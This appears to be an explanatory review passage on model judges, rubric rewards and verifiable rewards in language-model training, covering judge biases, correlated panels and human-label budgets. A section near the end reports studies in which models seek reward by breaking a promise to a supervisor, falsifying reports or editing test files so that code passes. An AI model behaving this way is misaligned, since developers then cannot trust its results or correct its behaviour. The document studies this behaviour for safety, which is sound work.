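The 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat all the conventional reward models, which suggests that reasoning helps. The larger trained judge's results don't show this on their own, because it was more than four times the size of the best conventional model and its advantage could have come from size alone. Llama also wrote out some reasoning, but its scores were barely useful, so writing out reasoning isn't enough. Most of the improvement came from using a capable reasoning model. Training it as a judge added 1.5 points on average, and the untrained version did better on one of the five competitions.

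The judge also had to train on the policy's own answers. Two judges trained on other models' answers produced policies that averaged 41.1 and 40.4, slightly worse than with no judge training. Meta similarly found that Llama 2's reward models needed fresh comparisons as the policy changed.

Reasoning helped less consistently on everyday chat. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before comparing pairs of its own answers, then learned from the scores. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% when it learned from the better of two conventional reward models. On creative writing, one of the conventional models produced the better policy.

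### Marking an answer against a rubric

A judge that reasons freely also chooses its own standards. A rubric sets the standards in advance, as a list of criteria for one particular prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a weighted average turns the verdicts into a reward:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight.

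*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights, to mark two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no working. Answer B works through the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq.

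| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A scores 9/17, or 0.53, and answer B scores 8/17, or 0.47. If whoever wrote the rubric had valued clear working a little more and given the last criterion a weight of 5, answer A would fall to 9/19, or 0.47, and answer B would rise to 10/19, or 0.53. Training would then favour the answer that recommends more than five times the advised dose.

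Gunjal and colleagues replaced the original numbers in their weighted-average method with fixed weights of 1.0 for "essential" criteria and 0.7 for "important" ones. The first two criteria here are essential and the next two important, so both answers would earn 1.7 out of 3.4. One of the remaining three criteria concerns the danger of correcting too fast, and it should break the tie in A's favour. A weighted average lets an answer make up for a serious mistake with enough small merits. Rubric writers can prevent this by giving no reward to an answer that fails a critical criterion.

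The team also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which let the judge decide how much each item counted. This worked better overall than the fixed weights, but the reason for a score is harder to trace.

### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which had supplied some of OpenAI's raters, used OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their group of 16 and less likely if they score below it.

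The best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, compared with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, it improved results by up to 7%. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 points to about 26. A smaller experiment compared different sources of reward, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

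| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

On HealthBench, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as those written from reference answers. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The improvement was much smaller on GPQA, which doesn't have this problem because it is multiple-choice.

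Weights made little difference on average. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so a weight that reverses one comparison may have no visible effect over thousands of comparisons. The choice of criteria mattered more. Using only the essential criteria cut the score to 34.9%, and using one generic list for every question also did worse than writing a rubric for each.

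### The same rubric with a different judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept Gunjal's rubrics and changed only the judge, training Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before this training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after it. The best judge therefore produced roughly twice the gain of the worst. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost the best of the five judges for medicine but the worst for science, so a judge that works well in one field may work poorly in another.

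Averaging two judges' scores may reduce dependence on either one, but the team found that it produced a worse policy than using the better judge alone. The policy scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two. The team got better results after making two changes.

The first change gives more weight to a confident judge. Suppose one judge puts 90% probability on a rating of 4 and 10% on a rating of 5, and another puts 50% each on 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, with variances of 0.09 and 1. Weighting each judge by 1/(1 + variance) gives weights of 0.92 and 0.50, so the combined rating is 3.71 instead of the plain average of 3.55.

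The second change is to ignore answers on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings for a medical answer differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the answer gets the average reward for its group, so it has no effect on training. With both changes, using DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together as judges produced a policy that scored 0.364, higher than using any single judge.

The evidence that the judge matters is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. The best disagreement threshold for medicine discarded about 5% of answers. A looser threshold that discarded 2% gave a policy that scored 0.273 on a smaller test set, compared with 0.314 when no answers were discarded. Such a large drop from discarding 2% of answers suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. On GPQA, where the team averaged five runs, the combined judges scored 0.412 and the best single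 judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Criteria that a judge applies inconsistently

A judge may also give different verdicts when it marks the same answer on the same criterion more than once. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had the judge mark each of 16 answers five times on every criterion. If one answer passes all five times and another never passes, the criterion separates them reliably. If one passes three times and the other twice, the difference is probably noise, but a single round of marking could have shown one passing and the other failing.

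The method estimates what share of the variation in an answer's average mark reflects real differences between answers:

$$\rho=\frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

K is the number of times the judge marks each answer, and φ is the correlation between two marks of the same answer. With five marks, a correlation of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.68, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.36. RAR² drops a criterion for the current prompt unless the marks give enough evidence that its reliability is at least 0.5. It also keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can protect a criterion they consider too important to drop.

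On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria's signals were unstable during training. Filtering raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7%, and its average over five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professional fields from 30.6% to 33.7%. Three human experts also checked 100 samples from each of two benchmarks. With each of four judges, the filtered signals agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time, 11 to 26 percentage points more than without filtering. This is encouraging, but the samples are small, and the criteria came from benchmarks that experts had written.

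When Yin's team made the judge always choose its most likely next token, its marks became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15 points lower than with high-effort reasoning. RAR² can filter out criteria that a judge marks erratically, but it can't detect those the judge consistently misapplies.

### Rewards that a program can compute

Mathematics and programming needed fewer raters early on because a program could often check the answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards as RLHF with the reward model replaced by a checking function. In mathematics, the function returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this kind of reward is the rubric formula with a single criterion.

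People still have to supply the problems and answers, or write the tests, unless a model does. Once these exist, a developer can check any number of attempts with no further human work, whereas a preference label covers only one pair of answers.

The approach works only where checking is simple. As *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes, a program can match a short answer against a known one, but that gives no immediate way to mark a long proof. Even final answers can be hard to check if there are many ways to write them. A program that compares text would reject "0 < x < 1" if the answer key had "the interval (0, 1)". Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases where Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether two answers were equivalent. Human labels supported o3 in 94% of them. This isn't Math-Verify's overall error rate, because the sample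 included only disagreements.

Errors in checking answers can make training lower a model's scores. Aggarwal's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and other complex expressions. The model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, but to 16.3 with Math-Verify. A small model built to check answers had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases, but training with it lowered the score to 9.5.

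A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and a simple check of the answer would still give it full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes methods that add criteria for the reasoning, including penalties for spurious steps. It also cites work in which training with both verifiable and rubric rewards did better than training with either alone.

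### From choosing answers to writing criteria

For all these rewards, people contribute their judgement before the policy writes anything. They decide what a good answer must contain, supply a reference answer or write the tests, and a model or program then marks the policy's answers. Gunjal and colleagues recommend wording each criterion so that a marker can apply it without specialist knowledge. A generalist rater could therefore check whether an answer recommends about 150 mEq, but a cheap model could do this too.

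How much the reference answers matter depends on the judge. They helped a lot in Gunjal's medical experiment. In RLLM, where the judge was far more capable than the policy, training with reference answers gave an average of 43.2, about the same as the 43.4 without them.

Rubrics must be written carefully, because a mistake in one affects every answer to that prompt, while a rater's mistake affects only one pair. One question in Gunjal's science set asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer says only, in one sentence, that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol, so the model that wrote the rubric had to invent most of the seven criteria. One of them, labelled "important", requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work.

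## Where do model judges go wrong?

Developers can correct some of a judge's biases easily. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders removes most position bias, and adjusting for length removes some of the reward for writing more. Other faults remain. A judge may be unable to identify the right answer. It may favor answers that resemble its own, or make the same mistakes as the other judges on a panel. A policy trained against one judge for long enough can also learn which flaws that judge misses.

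### Questions the judge can't answer

Judging an answer should be easier than writing one, because the judge has a finished attempt to examine. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *JudgeBench*, using exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and read much alike, so the judge had to find the mistake. Each judge saw all 350 pairs in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero.

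The team also had four models solve the questions themselves. The table lists the share of questions each model solved, then the share of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% / 57% | 63% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

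Overall, three of the four models did about as well at judging answers as at solving the problems themselves. That is a poor result for judging, since picking one answer at random and sticking to it would score 50%. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming.

Judges have improved a great deal since these models were released. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 81% on the same pairs when it reasoned at length. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested later models on Hard2Verify, where a judge has to find the faulty steps in a piece of reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and three others scored between 69 and 71. When Opus 4.6 reported a fault, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the real faults. Newer models probably miss fewer, though the answers they judge are also getting harder to check.

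A judge that lacks the answer can still do well if someone supplies it. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each. One question asks for the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease that starts in April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and two later payments of $9,000. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A model that counts only the money already paid would answer $3,000. If it makes the same mistake when judging, it will accept $3,000 and reject the correct answer.

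The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), with separate figures for the questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, its own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
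|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Each of these judges did worse on the questions it had got wrong when it wrote its own reference answer first, because it then compared the two answers with an incorrect reference. A human-written reference recovered most of the lost agreement. With human references, even the small Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

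A reference helps mainly because it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had verified them (agreement of 0.61 against 0.69, a difference within the margins of error). References that the researchers had deliberately made wrong cut agreement to 0.21, below the 0.46 without any reference. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for this part of MT-Bench, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

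Krumdick's judges date from 2024, but expert guidance still helps newer ones. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and human experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge still overrated the models' work. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best judge reached a kappa of 0.73 with legal experts, but the Claude and Gemini judges were too strict, wrongly failing about three items for every one they wrongly passed.

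A judge's bias toward passing or failing matters most when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, an answer that meets all ten criteria passes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. That is why *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower kappa, but its mistakes were more evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails.

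A confident explanation can also sway a model judge, much as it swayed the human raters in Wen's reading task. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers about images. All except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were more likely to accept an answer when it came with a plausible explanation.

### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. Krumdick's team, citing Panickssery et al. (2024), measured it by the mistakes judges made. On average, judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was especially large when a judge had no reference answer or used its own as the reference, and smaller when it had a human reference. This suggests that much of the bias comes from judges repeating the errors they made when answering. For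 example, a model that wrongly gives the cost of a lease as $3,000 will make the same error when it marks the answer. Judges might also favor familiar wording.

A judge may give its own work a high score because the work is good, so the score alone doesn't prove bias. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' real requests, compares each judge with two others. The table shows the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave to four models.

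| Model judged | Average of the two other judges | Sol's score | Points Sol took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol itself | 8.11 | 7.90 | 0.21 |
| Luna, Sol's smaller relative | 7.60 | 7.17 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.36 | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.22 | 6.40 | 1.82 |

Sol scored all four models lower than the other judges did, but the gap was much smaller for itself and its relative. This was enough to change the order. Sol put itself 1.5 points ahead of Opus 5, while the other two judges put Opus 5 slightly ahead. We can't tell from these figures which judges were right, and the other judges may also have favoured some models.

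In some tests, model judges show little bias towards their own work. In *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether models' advice respects the user's religion, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored its own advice 0.119 on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 0.087. The difference didn't change Gemini's rank, and the two judges' scores for Claude Sonnet 5 differed by only 0.002. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 1,116 science questions as correct or incorrect. It disagreed with Gemini's own marking once, in Gemini's favour. By contrast, *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the judge's scores for its own work were significantly biased.

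*Legal Research Bench* reports no leniency towards models from a judge's own company, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with the experts about those models. But a lenient judge would also disagree with the experts, so low agreement doesn't rule out leniency. It would be more informative to know whether the judges were more generous or harsher than the experts than to know how often they disagreed.

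Self-preference can also enter through the training data. If the model that writes or labels a policy's training examples, or a related model, also judges the result, the policy may win partly because it has learned patterns the judge favors. Researchers call this preference leakage. Experiments by Luo's and Gunjal's teams both carry this risk because the same model guided the training and scored the final test.

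In the rubric experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded every policy on HealthBench, which allows a rough check of how much leakage matters. On a set of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores got 0.296, compared with 0.310 for the policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.317 for the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. If leakage were the main influence, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores should have done best. Leakage may still have raised its score, but other differences between the judges mattered more.

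Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, but less so if that company trained its model on outputs from the first company's model. Multiple-choice tests and human evaluations avoid the problem, which is one reason to report them alongside a judge's scores.

### Why ten judges can be worth fewer than two

A panel seems a natural remedy for one judge's mistakes. Suppose n judges each mark an answer, each is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' mistakes. If ρ is 0, one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's. If it is 1, they are always right or wrong together. The share of judges who are right then varies from answer to answer with variance

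$$\text{Var}=\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

Suppose each judge is right with probability p = 0.8, so p(1 − p) is 0.16. The average of two independent judges has a variance of 0.16/2, or 0.08. The average of ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 has a variance of 0.16 × 5.5/10, or 0.088, so it is noisier. As the number of such judges grows, the variance falls only towards ρp(1 − p), or 0.08, so even a thousand would do about as well as two independent judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines panels of up to 178 reward models, calls this kind of limit a "redundancy floor".

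High agreement between judges doesn't reveal the correlation by itself, because accurate judges agree whenever they are both right. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are independent:

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$$

Suppose two model judges each pick the better of two answers 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If their mistakes have correlation ρ, the agreement rate is 0.82 + 0.18ρ, so judges that agree 90% of the time have a ρ of 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. With that correlation between every pair, ten judges are worth exactly two independent ones.

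Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google marked three larger models' answers to 615 questions, and all produced the same ranking. That ranking is unlikely to come from judges favouring their own companies, but all three could still be rewarding the same superficial quality. In Arena's analysis, even unanimous panels of model judges often disagreed with the human voter.

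Panels do help when their members miss different things. In *Reasoning Jury*, combining judges mostly recovered faults that a single judge had missed, and missing faults was Opus 4.6's weakness. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore consider which mistakes it makes as well as how many. A slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes may add more than a near copy of the first.

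### How training exploits a judge

A judge that ranks ordinary answers well can still reward bad ones when it is used to train a policy. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, including answers unlike any the judge's developers have checked. Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

Suppose an answer's real quality depends only on its length L in pages and equals 2L − L², so one page is ideal. A model judge assesses quality correctly but adds a point for every page.

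| Length | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Half a page | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| One page | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One and a half pages | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Training towards the judge's score improves the answers at first, but makes them worse once they run past one page, and the score doesn't show the change. A developer who tested the judge only on answers of up to one page would find that it ranked them perfectly. The penalty for straying from the starting model slows changes to the answers, but it applies to good and bad changes alike.

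Liu's team saw something similar with length. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% afterward. The trained policy scored 0.208 on the 1,000-prompt test, below the untrained model's 0.266, but that drop overstates the damage because the limit cut answers off. On the full test, which allowed much longer answers, policies trained with each of the five judges beat the untrained model.

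The team tried a length penalty on the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, which cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. This works for a fault that developers have noticed and can measure. Invented statistics and misplaced reassurance are harder for a program to count than characters.

### When a model learns what its grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without representing it. For example, if the judge scores longer answers higher, training makes long answers more likely. A more capable model may instead work out what the judge rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the judge rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers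 intend.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented articles and memos in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For a second copy, they reversed the preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the model had no example to imitate.

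In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate even before this fine-tuning, so the documents' main effect was to lower that rate to 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. When only the leadership wanted honesty, the model mostly ignored that preference. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

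The team also tested four checkpoints on 14 coding evaluations using harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices among those three changed much less, so a general improvement in absorbing documents or a greater readiness to obey any authority can't fully explain the shift toward the grader.

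This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader rather than a judge model, though Højmark's team counts reward models as graders too. A model that can learn what a set of tests rewards could plausibly learn what a rubric judge rewards, but the study didn't test that.

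Another experiment suggests that learning to exploit a faulty reward can make a model cater to graders in other ways. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the test files. Afterwards, the models' choice of coding style depended much more on what they believed the grader preferred, even though the documents had never mentioned the cheating. The average difference this belief made rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

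Reward-seeking also weakens the usual fix for a flawed reward, which is to add training cases that expose the flaw. A model that predicts how the corrected grader will judge its answers will earn full reward on those cases too, so training won't penalise the reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measurement as a warning during training, though they note that future models might recognise the implanted beliefs.

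### A policy and a judge from one starting point

Developers often build the judge from the same pretrained model as the policy, and self-rewarding methods use one model for both jobs. This matters for safety because, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, safeguards add less protection when their failures are correlated. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard alone.

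The same reasoning applies to one policy and one judge. Suppose the policy makes some factual mistake on 10% of prompts, and the judge shares or overlooks that kind of mistake on 10% of prompts. The probability that both fail on the same prompt is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If a policy and its judge each fail on 10% of questions, and their failures are independent, 1% of answers are wrong and get past the judge. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.045), so the judge misses more than half of the policy's mistakes. The judge's average accuracy is the same in both cases, and testing it on other models' answers might not reveal the difference.

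*JudgeBench* contains some evidence that models are worse at spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. The new pairs were somewhat harder in general, but that can't explain most of Sonnet's drop.

A judge can still be useful when it comes from the same model as the policy. In Lee's experiments, labels from a model the same size as the policy still improved the policy, and further training can give a judge skills that the policy lacks. On *JudgeBench*, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, while the ordinary version of Llama scored 41%. Some of that gain comes from scoring each answer separately, which prevents the reward model's verdict from changing with the order of the answers.

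A model judge is most likely to miss failures that it and the policy both acquired before their training diverged, such as a false belief from pretraining or a habit of treating passed tests as success. For ordinary chat, a few such failures may be acceptable. When the judge is also meant to catch dangerous behaviour, a developer needs at least one check that doesn't share the policy's origin.

### Are people any better?

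A defender of model judges can reply that people have shared biases too, and that generalist raters are also poor at marking answers they couldn't have written. Even experts disagree. In Krumdick's project, three annotators marked each answer using a reference. They were unanimous on 54% of the answers and reached no usable verdict on 14%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human labels inherit the biases in those labels, so some faults blamed on models come from people.

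Model judges are also much easier to audit than human raters. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes good reference answers in several languages and damages them in five ways, at two levels of severity. It then shows a judge each original and its damaged copy, in both orders, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the original is known to be better, and a developer can run thousands of these tests on every new version of a judge. Running the same tests on a team of raters would be slow and expensive, and the raters would get tired. But such an audit covers only the faults its designers thought of.

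Once developers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct its totals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into its estimates. In the simplest version of the idea, if a judge passes a share t of right answers, a share f of wrong ones and a share m of all answers, the share that are really right is

$$\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

A judge's error rates can change as a policy trains against it, so developers have to measure them again using new labels from a source they trust. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 66% of all answers. Correcting for its errors gives (66 − 30)/(90 − 30), so 60% of the answers are right. If training makes the policy more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge now passes 45% of its wrong answers, the overall pass rate rises to 72%. The old correction then gives 70%, so the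 policy appears to have improved by ten points even though its accuracy is still 60%. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

People can help catch faults that a model judge misses, even when they are less accurate than the judge, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose the judge misses 10% of serious faults. Adding a second model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' misses, leaves 5.5% of the faults undetected. Adding a person who misses 30%, independently of the judge, leaves only 3%. Real raters won't be fully independent, since a confident but wrong argument can persuade both people and models.

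## How many human labels are still needed when models do most of the labelling?

A developer who can't afford human labels for every pair has to choose which pairs people label. Suppose there are 1,000 preference pairs, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model judge picks the better answer 95% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones. Human raters are right 80% of the time on both.

| Who labels the pairs | Human labels | Correct labels |
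|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 880 |
| Raters alone | 1,000 | 800 |
| Raters take 200 pairs at random, judge takes the rest | 200 | 864 |
| Raters take the 200 hard pairs, judge takes the rest | 200 | 920 |

Spreading the human labels at random gives a worse dataset than using no raters, because most of those labels replace better ones from the model judge. Giving the hard pairs to raters and the rest to the judge, which researchers call routing, gives a better dataset than using either alone. The developer has to predict which pairs are hard, because nobody knows beforehand.

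### Predicting where a human label helps

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a routing method from the research institute Ai2. The team collected labels from crowdworkers on Prolific for more than 10,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4 label the same pairs. Each possible mixture of the two sets takes some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4. The team described each mixture by features of the pairs that went to people, such as prompt length and how similar the two answers were. They then fitted a regression to predict how well a reward model trained on a given mixture would score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. This let them compare many possible mixtures without training a reward model on each.

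Miranda's team found that a mix of human and model labels, about 37% of them human, beat the fully human dataset on RewardBench, and they saw similar patterns in other preference datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. Sending raters the hardest pairs is therefore not always best.

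The 37% doesn't include the human labels used to build the predictor, which covered the whole dataset. A developer saves money only by reusing the predictor on new pairs. RewardBench is also a doubtful target, because higher scores on it don't reliably carry over to other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer tests.

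### Matching full human labelling with 6–7% of the labels

A much lower figure comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, whose method uses a reward model to find the judge's likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The researchers subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and sort the pairs by the result.
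3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, so the label stays. A large negative one suggests a clear mistake, so the method swaps the label without asking anyone.
4. People label some of the pairs in between, starting with those next to the swapped ones.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the more trustworthy model labels. The process then starts again from step 2.

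A reward model can detect errors in its training data because most of GPT-4o's labels are right. If GPT-4o nearly always picks the answer that addresses the request, a label where it picked an irrelevant answer will stand out.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. Each round added human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole, and the final reward model then labelled everything. Using 6% of the human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 74.7% to 89.6%. Using 7% on Stiennon's summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. The table gives each policy's win rate against a model with only supervised training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

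| Source of the labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels weren't enough by themselves. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels left accuracy on the Anthropic data almost unchanged, at 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful model labels gave 75.8%. The full method, which does both, reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections have little effect when the model also trains on many more uncorrected mistakes that push it in the opposite direction.

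The 6–7% figure is probably too optimistic, because Xu and colleagues used edited labels from existing datasets instead of hiring raters. They looked up each human label the method called for in datasets of 161,000 and 93,000 training pairs. To edit the labels, they trained a reward model on all of the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. The edited labels served as the correct answers in every experiment.

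This editing had a reasonable purpose, since both datasets contain many mistakes. Policies trained on the edited labels also did better than those trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on the Anthropic data). But producing the "human" labels required a model and the complete set of original human labels. Every edited label also matched what a reward model had already predicted, which makes the edited labels easier for another reward model to learn.

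Real raters would also be less reliable on the pairs this method selects. Even Stiennon's researchers often disagreed on their hardest comparisons. If a developer needed three votes on each of these pairs, labelling 7% of the pairs would take 21% as many labels as judging every pair once. The experiment is good evidence that choosing the pairs is better than picking them at random, but it doesn't show that 7% is enough.

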